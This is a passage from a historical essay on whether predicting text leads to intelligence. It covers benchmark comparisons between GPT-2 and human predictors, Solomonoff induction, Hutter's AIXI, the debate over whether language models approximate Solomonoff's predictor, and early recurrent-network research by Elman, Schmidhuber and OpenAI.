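| GPT-2 on enwik8 | Wikipedia with formatting code | Up to 256 | 0.93 |

The alphabets make the comparison difficult. The text8 test uses the same 27 symbols as Shannon but spells out every digit, so "1984" becomes "one nine eight four". After the first letter or two of each digit, the rest is almost certain, which lowers the average. The enwik8 test has many more symbols, but it also contains repetitive formatting code. Capital letters and spacing together accounted for only 0.06 of the IBM model's 1.75 bits.

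The kind of text matters too. Shannon found that people did worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than on ordinary literary prose, and nobody in his study or Cover and King's tried to predict Wikipedia. Shannon's guesser also saw at most 100 letters of context, while GPT-2 could use up to 1,024 tokens, usually several thousand letters. On the other hand, GPT-2 was not trained on text8's odd format.

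GPT-2 might also have seen parts of the test during training. Brown and colleagues at IBM had warned in 1992 that even subtle knowledge of the test text can make a model look much better than it is. Radford and colleagues removed Wikipedia from the training data, but other websites quote and copy it. They found that 3.94% of the eight-word sequences in the text8 test also occurred in GPT-2's training data, and 6.31% of those in enwik8. This overlap is too small to explain most of the improvement since 1992. Even if GPT-2 had predicted 4% of text8 perfectly, its average on the rest would have been only about 1.02 bits.

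GPT-2 therefore predicted text far better than the trigram models, and was probably near human level on this measure. Its score falls within Shannon's range for people, so his experiment cannot show whether GPT-2 or people predicted better. A fair comparison would require people and models to predict the same text.

Even rough equality with people is a problem for Mahoney's claim, because GPT-2 still failed most factual questions and had clearly not solved artificial intelligence. One likely reason it could score so well despite these failures is that bits per character is an average over every letter. Much of the score depends on spelling, common phrases and grammar, while relatively few words require an understanding of the passage. A model can make up for mistakes on those words by estimating the probabilities of more routine text more precisely than a person does.

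### What language modellers expected

Most researchers who built statistical language models before 2000 wanted them for specific tasks. *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000), a review of the field, explains how speech recognition systems used them. Given a sound recording A, the system looks for the sentence s with the highest value of P(A | s) × P(s). The first factor measures how well the sentence fits the sound, and the language model supplies the second, which is how likely the sentence is in the first place. "Their house" and "there house" sound the same, so the system needs the language model to choose between them. In translation, the language model helps the system choose the most natural of several possible sentences.

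Brown and colleagues at IBM also listed handwriting recognition, spelling correction and the transcription of stenographers' notes, and said that lower cross-entropy led directly to better performance on such tasks. This is an early form of the link that GPT-3 later showed across a much wider range of skills. But Brown and colleagues meant that a better language model would improve systems built for those tasks, not that the model itself would learn to do them.

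Rosenfeld wrote that statistical language modelling mostly estimates the probability of a sequence of words, whereas computational linguistics mostly estimates the hidden structure behind it, such as its grammar and the senses of its words. He acknowledged that the fields overlapped. In his view, the final test of a language model was whether it reduced errors in the application it was built for.

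Rosenfeld also thought that the gains from the growing supply of online text, which had been dramatic, were levelling off. An informal IBM estimate suggested that trigram models would stop improving after a few billion words. He wrote that the models then in use were unlikely to improve by a significant factor even if online text kept growing exponentially.

He had good reasons for this. When a trigram model was trained on 38 million words of newspaper articles, a third of the three-word sequences in new articles from the same source had not appeared in the training text. Models also adapted poorly to new material. For modelling casual telephone conversations, 2 million words of transcribed calls were much more useful than 140 million words of television and radio news. People could easily improve on a model's predictions, apparently by reasoning about language, common sense and the subject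 of the text.

Rosenfeld concluded from this that researchers should give the models more knowledge of language. He quoted Jelinek, the best-known champion of the statistical approach, who had said in 1995 that researchers must "put language back into language modeling". In 1992 the IBM team had called the trigram idea "almost moronic" from a linguistic point of view, and they expected work on grammar, meaning and discourse to produce better predictions. These researchers were criticising their own method, while many linguists still followed Noam Chomsky in rejecting such models as accounts of grammar.

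Attempts to add linguistic knowledge had already produced mixed results. One system that combined grammar rules with a trigram model cut speech recognition errors by 15% in a narrow field, but Rosenfeld described most attempts as only modestly successful. He proposed, among other things, asking people to correct the model's groupings of words and supplying expert beliefs about language that the model would revise as it processed more data.

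Rosenfeld was right that trigram models had little room left to improve, and he limited that forecast to the models then in use. He also wrote, more generally, that "one can only go so far without knowledge". GPT-2 is strong evidence against this claim if it refers to knowledge supplied by experts, because GPT-2 made much better predictions without any hand-written grammar. If the claim is only that good prediction requires knowledge, GPT-2 doesn't contradict it, since it learned some facts and grammar from its training text.

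A short passage by Rosenfeld on vocabulary came closer to the mechanism that later models used. Most models of the time, he noted, treated "bank" as no closer to "loan" than to "Brazil", so what they learned about one word did not carry over to similar words. He thought it promising to represent words by a much smaller set of underlying dimensions, and cited a system that had lowered perplexity by 30% this way. The GPT models also represent each token as a list of numbers, and learn those numbers by predicting text.

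## Solomonoff's theory of universal prediction

The designers of a trigram model decide in advance what kind of pattern it can find. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff wanted a predictor that could find any pattern a computer program can express. He had the idea in 1960 and developed it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). His method, now known as Solomonoff induction, defines perfect prediction exactly, but no real machine can fully carry it out. Several recent papers argue that language models approximate it.

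### How the predictor works

Solomonoff treated all learning from evidence as continuing a sequence of symbols. Suppose the symbols are 0 and 1, and we have a universal computer, which can run any program written as a string of bits. The predictor works in four steps.

1. List every program for the computer.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits.
3. Discard every program whose output does not begin with the data seen so far.
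4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, and do the same for 1. Each symbol's share of the total is its probability.

A program L bits long has a weight of 2^−L, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the method favours short programs. This is a form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations should be preferred. No program on the list may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

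Suppose the data so far are 010101 and the list has only three programs, with made-up lengths.

| Program | Length | Weight | After 010101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 4 bits | 1/16 | Discarded at the second symbol |
| Print 01 over and over | 5 bits | 1/32 | Kept, prints 0 next |
| Print 010101, then 1 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | Kept, prints 1 next |

The second program has eight times the weight of the third, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If the next symbol is 0, the third program drops out too. The real list is infinite, and some of the remaining programs will always break the pattern later, but they have less and less of the weight.

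Because most real data involve chance, *Algorithmic Probability* (Solomonoff, 2009) describes a version in which each program encodes a rule for assigning probabilities. No single symbol can refute a rule that gives 0 a probability of 0.7 at every step, so the predictor lowers the rule's weight instead of discarding it. The weight becomes 2^−L × S, where S is the probability the rule gave to all the data so far.

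Applying −log₂ to this weight gives L − log₂ S bits, which is the length of the program plus the length of the data after an arithmetic coder has compressed them using the program's predictions. Solomonoff's method therefore counts the size of the model. Counting that size made a large difference when researchers used Llama 2 to compress Wikipedia.

### A limit on the predictor's errors

Solomonoff acknowledged in the abstract of his 1964 paper that "few rigorous results are presented". In a later lecture, *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he recalled that he couldn't at first prove that the method predicted well. He found the proof after reviewing a paper by David Willis in 1968, and published it in 1978.

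The central idea is short. Suppose the data come from a rule that a 20-bit program can state. The predictor's probability for any data x is a weighted sum over all the rules, so it cannot be smaller than the correct rule's contribution:

M(x) ≥ 2^−20 × μ(x)

Here M(x) is the predictor's probability for the data and μ(x) is the correct rule's. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + 20

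The predictor's total surprise is therefore at most 20 bits more than that of someone who knew the correct rule from the start, however long the data are. Over a million symbols, the average excess is at most 0.00002 bits per symbol.

If the rule involves no chance, the same reasoning limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol with the larger share of the weight. Each wrong guess then removes at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^−20, because the correct program is never ruled out, so the predictor makes at most 20 wrong guesses.

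Solomonoff's own theorem limits the differences between the predictor's probability for each next bit and the true probability. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, he states that the squares of these differences add up, on average, to no more than about ½ K ln 2, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data's source, the length of the shortest program that describes it. For K = 20, the limit is about 6.9, so even in an endless sequence the predictor's probability would be wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 690 times on average.

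The theorem limits the total error but not when it occurs. Solomonoff imagined asking a system about algebra until it made few errors, then switching to linguistics, where it would make large errors again. The theorem allows this because a source that can answer both kinds of question takes a longer program to describe.

Nobody knows K for human writing, but it must be far more than 20 bits, since it has to cover many facts about the world. If it were a billion bits, the predictor could use a billion more bits than the ideal before catching up. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so that is about as much information as a billion letters contain. The guarantee would still hold, but learning could be slow.

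### Hutter's AIXI and a definition of intelligence

Solomonoff's method makes predictions but doesn't choose actions. In the early 2000s the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it into a theory of an ideal agent, which he called AIXI. AIXI considers a list of programs that represent possible environments. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards, which are numbers the agent tries to maximise.

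AIXI weights these programs by length and discards those that conflict with what has happened so far. It then calculates the total reward it can expect after each possible action, assuming it will keep learning and choosing well. It takes the action with the highest expected total, observes the result and repeats the calculation. For example, it may pull an unfamiliar lever if enough of the weight is on programs in which doing so leads to a large reward later.

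Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this theory into a definition. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave an agent π the score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment with a 3-bit shortest description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit shortest description has a weight of 1/1,024, so reward in the simpler environment counts 128 times as much.

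This is very different from a test of paid work such as the Remote Labor Index, because the simplest environments dominate the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a computer can only approach the exact score in the limit, so it is not easy to build a usable test from the definition.

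Legg and Hutter's definition gives prediction a central role but doesn't support the claim that intelligence is only prediction. Under the definition, a perfect predictor that never acted would get no credit for its predictions alone. AIXI needs a goal and a way to plan in addition to prediction.

### What Solomonoff expected of real machines

Solomonoff's convergence theorem supports the claim that an ideal predictor would draw the best possible conclusions from evidence, as long as the data come from a computable source. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends his theory as an account of inductive reasoning. The theorem does not imply the separate claim that training a neural network to predict text would produce something close to an ideal predictor, because it is not about networks, training or text.

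Solomonoff said in his lecture that his main goal was "strong AI", by which he meant a program that could solve most scientific problems much better than people can. He also recalled that members of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence voted at a meeting in about 1984 that probability was irrelevant to AI. He presented a paper at a protest workshop the following year. He was recalling these events much later, but the paper shows that he publicly defended probability as a basis for AI.

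That paper, *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), describes a system very different from GPT-2, one that searches through possible solutions to a problem and uses each one's probability to decide how long to spend on it. If the correct solution has probability 0.001 and takes one second to test, the search takes less than 2,000 seconds.

Solomonoff warned that his result did not solve most of AI, because it assumes that the probabilities already contain all the knowledge needed. He expected people to supply much of this knowledge by translating known problem-solving methods into probabilities, and the system to learn more from worked examples. He was right to put learning and probability at the centre of AI, but he did not foresee that predicting ordinary text would provide so much of the knowledge.

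### In-context learning as Bayesian prediction

The best argument for a link between Solomonoff's predictor and language models comes from in-context learning. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it as evidence arrives. Solomonoff's predictor does this with programs as its hypotheses. A language model might do something similar, with possible tasks as its hypotheses and the prompt as its evidence.

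Suppose a prompt contains "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and "Australia: Canberra", followed by "Turkey:". The list could be of capitals or of largest cities, and a model might start with probabilities of 30% and 70% for these. The first two examples fit both equally well. "Canberra" might have a probability of 0.95 in a list of capitals and 0.05 in a list of largest cities, where it would be a mistake. The probability of capitals then rises to 0.285/(0.285 + 0.035), or about 89%, and the model should favour "Ankara" over "Istanbul".

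In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed that language models acquire the ability to learn from examples in a prompt because the documents they train on are coherent over long stretches. A model can better predict the end of a biography if it infers from the beginning what kind of document it is. The same skill lets it infer what the examples in a prompt have in common.

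They tested the idea on a small artificial data set with this kind of coherence. After training on it, both transformers (the type of neural network used in the GPT models) and LSTMs (another type) learned in context. Larger models were better at this, even when their training loss was the same. As with large language models, the order of the examples affected the results, and examples sometimes made performance worse. The experiment shows that predicting coherent documents can be enough to produce in-context learning, but it only suggests that GPT-3 learns in context for the same reason.

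*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives a more general mathematical result. It describes a training process that repeatedly picks a task at random and generates a sequence from it. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss on these sequences is exactly a Bayesian mixture of the tasks, which weights each task by how common it was in training and how well it fits the sequence so far. If each task had a probability of about 2^−K, this mixture would be Solomonoff's predictor.

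But web pages don't come from randomly chosen programs. Even a predictor trained perfectly on them would be a mixture of the sources of human writing, in the proportions in which people publish it. It would probably be more useful to people than Solomonoff's predictor, but it would lack his guarantee for every computable pattern.

Real language models may not be exact Bayesian predictors either. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data does not matter. For example, if such a learner gives an outcome a probability of 60%, then generates the next data point from its own predictions and updates on it, its new probability must still average 60% across the points it could have generated. A language model's average can drift from its starting value. This is evidence against exact Bayesian inference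 on data whose order does not matter, but the models could still be approximately Bayesian, and order does matter in ordinary text.

The Bayesian account also bears on whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt or recognises old ones. Solomonoff's predictor starts with every program in its list of hypotheses, so it learns only by changing the weight it gives each one. For a language model, the useful question is therefore how wide a range of tasks it can represent and combine.

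### Training networks on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to bring neural networks closer to Solomonoff's ideal by changing the training data. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each program for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict its output in sequences of up to 256 symbols.

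Larger networks predicted the outputs better. Transformers trained on these outputs also did slightly better on a separate set of tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, which suggests they had learned some generally useful patterns. In another experiment, the team trained networks on data from a simpler family of random sources, for which an optimal Bayesian predictor is known. The largest transformer matched that predictor, but not on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training.

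Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that training a network on the output of random programs leads to Solomonoff's predictor in the limit. The proof assumes unlimited data, a network able to represent that predictor and a training method able to find it. They call the last two assumptions "unrealistic" and say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal. They also suggest, but do not prove, that in-context learning might be a sign that language models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

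### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Some papers make the link more directly. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) present it as a set of hypotheses, including that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than other networks do. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) say they have proved that training approximates Solomonoff's weights and that next-token prediction approximates his predictor.

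The argument starts from the fact that a language model can compress text. A program containing the compressed version can reproduce the text, so it is on Solomonoff's list. Together, such programs contribute part of the text's total weight, and their contribution grows as the model predicts better.

This proves that the contribution is never larger than the total, but not that it gets close to it. Suppose the total, which is the text's probability under Solomonoff's method, is 2^−100, and training raises the contribution from 2^−200 to 2^−180. The contribution has grown about a million times, but it is still only 2^−80 of the total. Wan and Mei then derive their result about next-token prediction by assuming that the two quantities are approximately equal, which is the step that most needs proof.

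They also build the model's parameters into the universal computer, so the parameters don't count toward the program's length. Llama 2's 14 gigabytes of parameters come to about 112 billion bits. Including them in the program in that form would divide its weight by 2 to the power of 112 billion.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that the training loss rewards a model only for matching its training data and gives no extra weight to shorter programs. They accept that a network could still learn to favour shorter programs, but say the cause would have to lie outside the loss, such as in the network's design or the choice of data.

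They also tested 26 models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits generated by simple programs. They compared the models with a basic code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. By the same reasoning as in the 20-bit example, a mixture that gives this code a weight of 10% can never need more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits beyond what the code needs. After 24 digits, the best model had needed 4.5 bits more than the code, and the median model had needed 36.5 bits more.

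This rules out a mixture with that particular weight, but Solomonoff's theory does not require the weight to be 10%. Over 256 digits, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as would happen with a mixture that gave the code a smaller weight. Other models kept falling further behind, which is better evidence against the idea that language models in general approximate Solomonoff's predictor. But all the models were much smaller than GPT-3, so the test doesn't show how the largest models would do.

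Even a close approximation might not keep the ideal predictor's guarantee. Li and Teng studied predictors whose total loss, averaged over all tasks, is slightly higher than the ideal's. If the excess is η bits, the extra error on a single task can reach about η × 2^K, where K is the length of the task's description in bits. For a task with a 20-bit description, 2^K is about a million, so an average excess of 0.01 bits could mean around 10,000 bits of extra error on that task. The extra error stays close to η when averaged over tasks in their training proportions. A model can therefore do very well on common tasks and badly on rare ones, and extra training on the rare ones should help.

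### Objections to the ideal

Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable because some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general method can identify them all. Solomonoff also gave a simple proof that no computable predictor can have the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one the predictor rates as more likely, so the predictor is always wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing its guesses, so Solomonoff's predictor would eventually learn it.

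Solomonoff considered his predictor's incomputability a minor drawback. People used approximations to the square root of 2 long before they fully understood the number, and they can approximate his predictor too by testing more programs for longer. He acknowledged that, unlike with the square root of 2, nobody can know how far an approximation of the predictor is from the ideal, though he argued that in practice people need to know only how well it predicts, which they can measure on new data. This is a reasonable answer for an engineer, but it means confidence in a real system has to come from tests, not from the theorem.

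The predictor also depends on the choice of universal computer. A program that takes 20 bits on one computer may take far more on another. The extra length is at most the length of a program that lets the second computer imitate the first, but this can be large compared with the amount of data. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that a very wide range of ways of choosing random programs give universal predictors. We can therefore infer little from universality alone about a predictor's predictions after a small amount of data.

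For a long time Solomonoff saw this dependence on the choice of computer as a serious flaw. He later decided it was useful, because the choice provides a way to include prior knowledge. If the computer has short instructions for the concepts a problem requires, the correct program will be short and learning will be fast. In his lecture he called it a "half truth" that one universal predictor could serve for all problems, since it would learn most of them very slowly. He thought people can learn to walk and talk only because they are born with good prior knowledge of the world.

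The theory's most serious limitation for anyone trying to build an intelligent machine is that it doesn't show which practical method will work. Solomonoff used it to design a search through possible solutions, while Grau-Moya and colleagues used it to choose training data for neural networks. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes another attempt, inspired by the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia, to approximate the ideal compressor with a neural network. A researcher in 1990 could have accepted every theorem about Solomonoff induction and still had no reason to expect more from a large neural network trained on text than from a search through short programs.

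## Recurrent networks that learned by predicting sequences

Solomonoff's theory gave no reason to prefer neural networks, but by 1990 a few researchers were training small ones to predict what comes next in a sequence. A neural network consists of simple units, each holding a number, and its parameters are mainly the strengths of the connections between them. Many of these researchers used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory of it. In the basic version, the memory changes at each step according to this formula:

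hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the current item, hₜ₋₁ is the memory left by the previous step, and W and U are tables of connection strengths that the network learns. The function tanh keeps each number in the memory between −1 and 1. Further connections turn the new memory, hₜ, into a prediction of the next item. A trigram model ignores everything before the last two words, but in a recurrent network an early word can, in principle, affect a prediction hundreds of words later.

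### Elman's experiments

By 1988, Jeffrey Elman of the University of California, San Diego, had introduced a recurrent network that learned by predicting sequences. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland reported in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988) that this network could learn the rules of a small artificial grammar perfectly by predicting the next symbol.

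In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) first trained a network to predict the next bit in a stream of 3,000. The first two bits in each group of three were random, and the third was 1 if those two differed and 0 if they matched. After training, the network's error was low at every third bit, the only one that could be predicted. In another test, he ran 200 artificial sentences together without spaces and trained a network to predict the next letter. Its errors were largest at the beginnings of words, as with Shannon's human guessers, so they roughly indicated where each word started.

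For his best-known experiment, Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". The corpus contained 27,354 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 29. Each word switched on a different input unit, so nothing in the input showed that "cat" was more like "dog" than like "smash". The network had 150 hidden units, which hold its memory, and it went through the corpus six times.

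The network could rarely predict the exact next word, because several verbs can follow "woman", for example. But its output came close to the actual frequencies with which words followed each context. Elman then averaged the hidden units' values for each word over all its occurrences and grouped the words by similarity. This separated nouns from verbs and divided the nouns into living and non-living things, with smaller groups such as humans, animals, food and breakable objects. When he replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", the hidden units' values put it in much the same place among the other words, without any further training.

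These groups were in the corpus from the start, because Elman's program used them to build the sentences. Only breakable objects could follow "smash", for example. The experiment therefore shows that a predictor can recover categories from word order when those categories strongly determine the order, but not how much of English a network could learn this way.

Elman wrote that the network had no information that would "ground" its categories in the real world, and he expected a realistic learner to combine language with information about its surroundings. He also wrote that "prediction is not the major goal of the language learner". He had shown that prediction could uncover structure, but he did not forecast that it would lead to general intelligence.

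### Schmidhuber's history compression

Recurrent networks had trouble learning connections between items far apart in a sequence. During training, the error signal passes back through every step between the error and its cause, and it usually weakens on the way. If each step halves it, only about a millionth is left after 20 steps. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Jürgen Schmidhuber in Munich, analysed this problem in his 1991 thesis.

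Schmidhuber's solution was to shorten the sequence. He described the method in a 1991 conference paper, *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, and called the principle history compression.

1. A lower network learns to predict its next input from the previous ones.
2. If a prediction is right, the network passes nothing on. If it is wrong, the network passes up the actual input and the time at which it occurred.
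3. A higher network receives only these surprises and learns to predict the next one.
4. When a network stops improving, the system fixes its connection strengths and adds another network above it.

Suppose every sequence starts with A or B, continues with the same 20 filler symbols, and ends with X if it began with A and Y if it began with B. The lower network soon learns to predict the filler but not the link between the first symbol and the last. It passes up only the two symbols it can't predict, so they are adjacent in the higher network's input and the link is easy to learn. The full sequence can still be recovered from the unpredicted symbols and a copy of the lower network, much as Shannon's imaginary twin could recover a text from a list of guess numbers.

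Schmidhuber also described a version with only two networks, in which the lower network learns to predict the higher one's internal state as well as its own next input. This trains it to retain early symbols that matter later, so it predicts more of its inputs correctly, and ideally the higher network becomes unnecessary. On a task with gaps of 20 steps, ordinary recurrent networks had not improved after more than a million training sequences, while the two-network system usually learned the task with fewer than 5,000. The sequences were artificial, and Schmidhuber acknowledged having no proof that the two-network version would always be stable.

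Schmidhuber recommended training a network to predict its next input "no matter what your final goals are", because the shorter description would make later tasks easier to learn. This is close to the reasoning behind pretraining. But in *Learning Complex, Extended Sequences Using the Principle of History Compression* (1992), he also concluded that "only unexpected inputs can be relevant". The GPT models instead process every token, including those that were easy to predict.

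### World models for agents

Schmidhuber also wanted to use prediction to help machines act. His 1990 paper *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* describes an agent with two recurrent networks. One, the controller, chooses actions. The other, a model of the environment, learns to predict what the agent will sense after each action, including signals of "pain" and "pleasure". If the model predicts pain, the training program can trace that prediction back through the model to the actions responsible and adjust the controller. Like Hutter's later AIXI, the system combines a predictor with a goal.

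Others had similar ideas at the time. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) trained a network to model an unknown environment, used it to plan actions, and tested the method on a robotics task and on balancing a pole.

Schmidhuber returned to the idea much later. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a recurrent network to model environments commonly used to test learning agents. They then trained an agent entirely inside a simulation generated by its world model and transferred what it learned to the actual environment. The related paper *World Models* (2018) describes this work as distilling ideas from papers published between 1990 and 2015.

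### Neural networks that predicted text

In the mid-1990s Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil used a neural network to compress ordinary text. *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*, the conference version of an article published in 1996, describes the network, which was not recurrent. It predicted the next character from the previous five, and its predictions were used with arithmetic coding to compress the text. A table covering every combination of six characters from their 80-character alphabet would have needed about 262 billion entries, but the network could generalise to combinations that were not in its training data.

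Schmidhuber and Heil trained their neural network on 40 articles from the newspaper *Münchner Merkur*, each 10,000 to 20,000 characters long. Their program compressed new articles from the same paper by a factor of 2.72, compared with 2.29 for gzip. On articles from another newspaper, the factors were 2.20 and 2.03. These figures don't count the size of the network, which the sender and receiver would both already have. The program was about a thousand times slower than standard compressors. Schmidhuber and Heil called neural networks "promising tools for loss-free data compression" and made no claim about understanding. Mahoney (2000) followed their approach in his own compressor.

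In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) trained a network to predict whole words. The network represented each word as a list of 30 to 100 numbers, which it learned while learning to predict. If "cat" and "dog" had similar numbers, training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom also led the network to give a higher probability to a sentence about a dog running in a room. Rosenfeld had thought this kind of representation promising.

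Bengio and colleagues trained one version on 800,000 words of the Brown Corpus. Averaging its predictions with those of a trigram model gave a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model. On about 14 million words of Associated Press news, the figures were 109 and 117. The second improvement is only about 0.1 bits per word, and training took around three weeks on 40 processors.

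Like the IBM team, Bengio and colleagues wanted better language models for uses such as speech recognition and translation. They expected to need faster training and larger networks for texts of hundreds of millions of words or more. They also planned to add knowledge from dictionaries and grammars, which the GPT models did not need.

*Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Martens and Hinton, 2011) made the link between prediction and understanding explicit. It said that a model can compress text well by learning vocabulary, grammar and simple associations, such as "milk" often following "cow", but that after a certain point further improvement "must result from a deeper understanding of the text's meaning". It also repeated Marcus Hutter's view that reaching the limit of text compression requires something "equivalent to intelligence", but described this as more speculative.

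Their recurrent network had 4.9 million parameters and predicted one character at a time. They trained it for five days on eight graphics processors, using about 100 megabytes of text from each of three sources. On Wikipedia it averaged 1.60 bits per character, compared with 1.51 for Mahoney's compressor PAQ. Training on more than ten times as much Wikipedia text lowered the network's average only to 1.55, which suggested that the network was too small to benefit much from more data.

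The network had still learned some structure that a table of short sequences would miss. It could close a bracket about 30 characters after opening it. When given seven scrambled words from *Anna Karenina*, with two words of context on either side, it ranked the correct order first among the 5,040 possible orders 34% of the time. But the text it generated made little sense. For example, one passage began with the claim that the meaning of life "is the tradition of the ancient human reproduction".

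Sutskever and colleagues suggested that "brute force alone" might be enough for much better performance if they could train networks with billions of connections. GPT-2, released eight years later, had 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers were right about the scale, but they raised it only as a possibility, and for language modelling rather than general intelligence.

### The sentiment neuron

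By 2017 Sutskever was at OpenAI. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network only to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network was a variant of the LSTM, a 1990s design with memory units that preserve information over many steps. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

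The researchers then trained a simple classifier to judge whether a text was positive or negative, using the network's 4,096 memory values as its input. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time, compared with the previous record of 90.2%, set by a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the new classifier needed 232 labelled examples to match that record, while the earlier systems had trained on 6,920.

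Most of the network's information about sentiment came from a single unit, which became known as the sentiment neuron. A classifier that used only this unit labelled 92.3% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for one that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network mostly wrote reviews with the corresponding sentiment.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that removing the sentiment neuron barely reduced a classifier's accuracy and sometimes improved it. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than one that used the sentiment neuron alone. These results undermine the idea that the network stored almost everything it knew about sentiment in one place, and suggest that this knowledge was spread widely through the network. They don't undermine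 the more important finding that the network learned about sentiment by predicting text.

The network's results were much less impressive on text unlike its training data. On Yelp reviews of businesses, it scored 95.2%, slightly below a simple classifier based on word sequences. It did badly at judging how closely related two image captions were. Radford and colleagues suggested training on a wider mix of text, and GPT-2 was later trained on such a mix, taken from 8 million web pages.

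OpenAI wrote that its researchers "were very surprised" that predicting characters had led the network to discover sentiment. They believed that this was a "general property" of certain large networks trained to predict the next step in their input. That forecast could have failed in later networks, but GPT-2 supported it within two years.

### What transformers kept and dropped

The GPT models kept most of this approach. They also learn by prediction, represent words or tokens as learned lists of numbers, and apply what they have learned to other tasks.

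Transformers dropped the running memory that recurrent networks relied on. A transformer has direct access to every earlier token in its context, so information about an error does not have to travel back through hundreds of steps. It can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which makes it much easier to train on large amounts of text.

Transformers returned to an approach that Elman had rejected, in which a network receives a whole sequence at once. He argued that such a network must have a fixed maximum input length and will have trouble recognising the same pattern in different positions. The length limit is real, but longer contexts made it less important, and transformers learned to recognise patterns across positions well enough. Recurrence was a reasonable choice in 1990, when computers were too slow for the alternative, but it turned out not to be essential.

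Recurrent networks were also viable in principle. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, both LSTMs and transformers learned from examples in a prompt, so the main advantage of transformers may have been that researchers could train them efficiently at a very large scale.

### Schmidhuber's claims to priority

Schmidhuber has long argued that his group's work in 1990 and 1991 anticipated much of modern AI. Some of these claims have good documentary support. In *Five Months in Munich*, Andreas Maier traces two ideas to a technical report of 30 April 1991: training a deep recurrent network by prediction before using it for other tasks, and distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce what another has learned. Maier also credits the decades of later work that made these ideas succeed at scale.

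The broader claims are weaker. Elman's network was learning by prediction in 1988, and Schmidhuber's 1991 paper cites Elman. Thrun and colleagues were working on learned world models in the same year as Schmidhuber. He has a good claim to the idea of using prediction to prepare deep recurrent networks for other tasks, but not to the general idea of training a network to predict its next input.

The method that worked came later. Schmidhuber's hierarchy solved artificial tasks, and his text compressor used only five characters of context. *Deep Learning* (2020), his own history of this period, describes a move "From Unsupervised Pre-Training to Pure Supervised Learning" and dates it to 1991–95 and 2006–11. LSTM, which he and Hochreiter published in 1997, could bridge long gaps more reliably and without a hierarchy of predictors. Predictive pretraining was therefore one of several methods he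 developed, and he did not pursue it consistently through to something like GPT.

### Text, the senses and the scale of the data

These researchers were all right that a network could learn useful things by prediction, but some claimed more for the idea than others. Schmidhuber's 1991 recommendation of prediction for almost any goal was unusually bold. Sutskever and colleagues connected prediction to understanding in 2011. In 2017, OpenAI made the most specific forecast and had the best evidence.

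None of the early papers estimated how much text a generally capable system would need. The 2011 paper came closest to forecasting scale, but it estimated only the size of the network. Elman's corpus had fewer than 30,000 words, and by 2017 Radford and colleagues were using roughly 250,000 times as much text.

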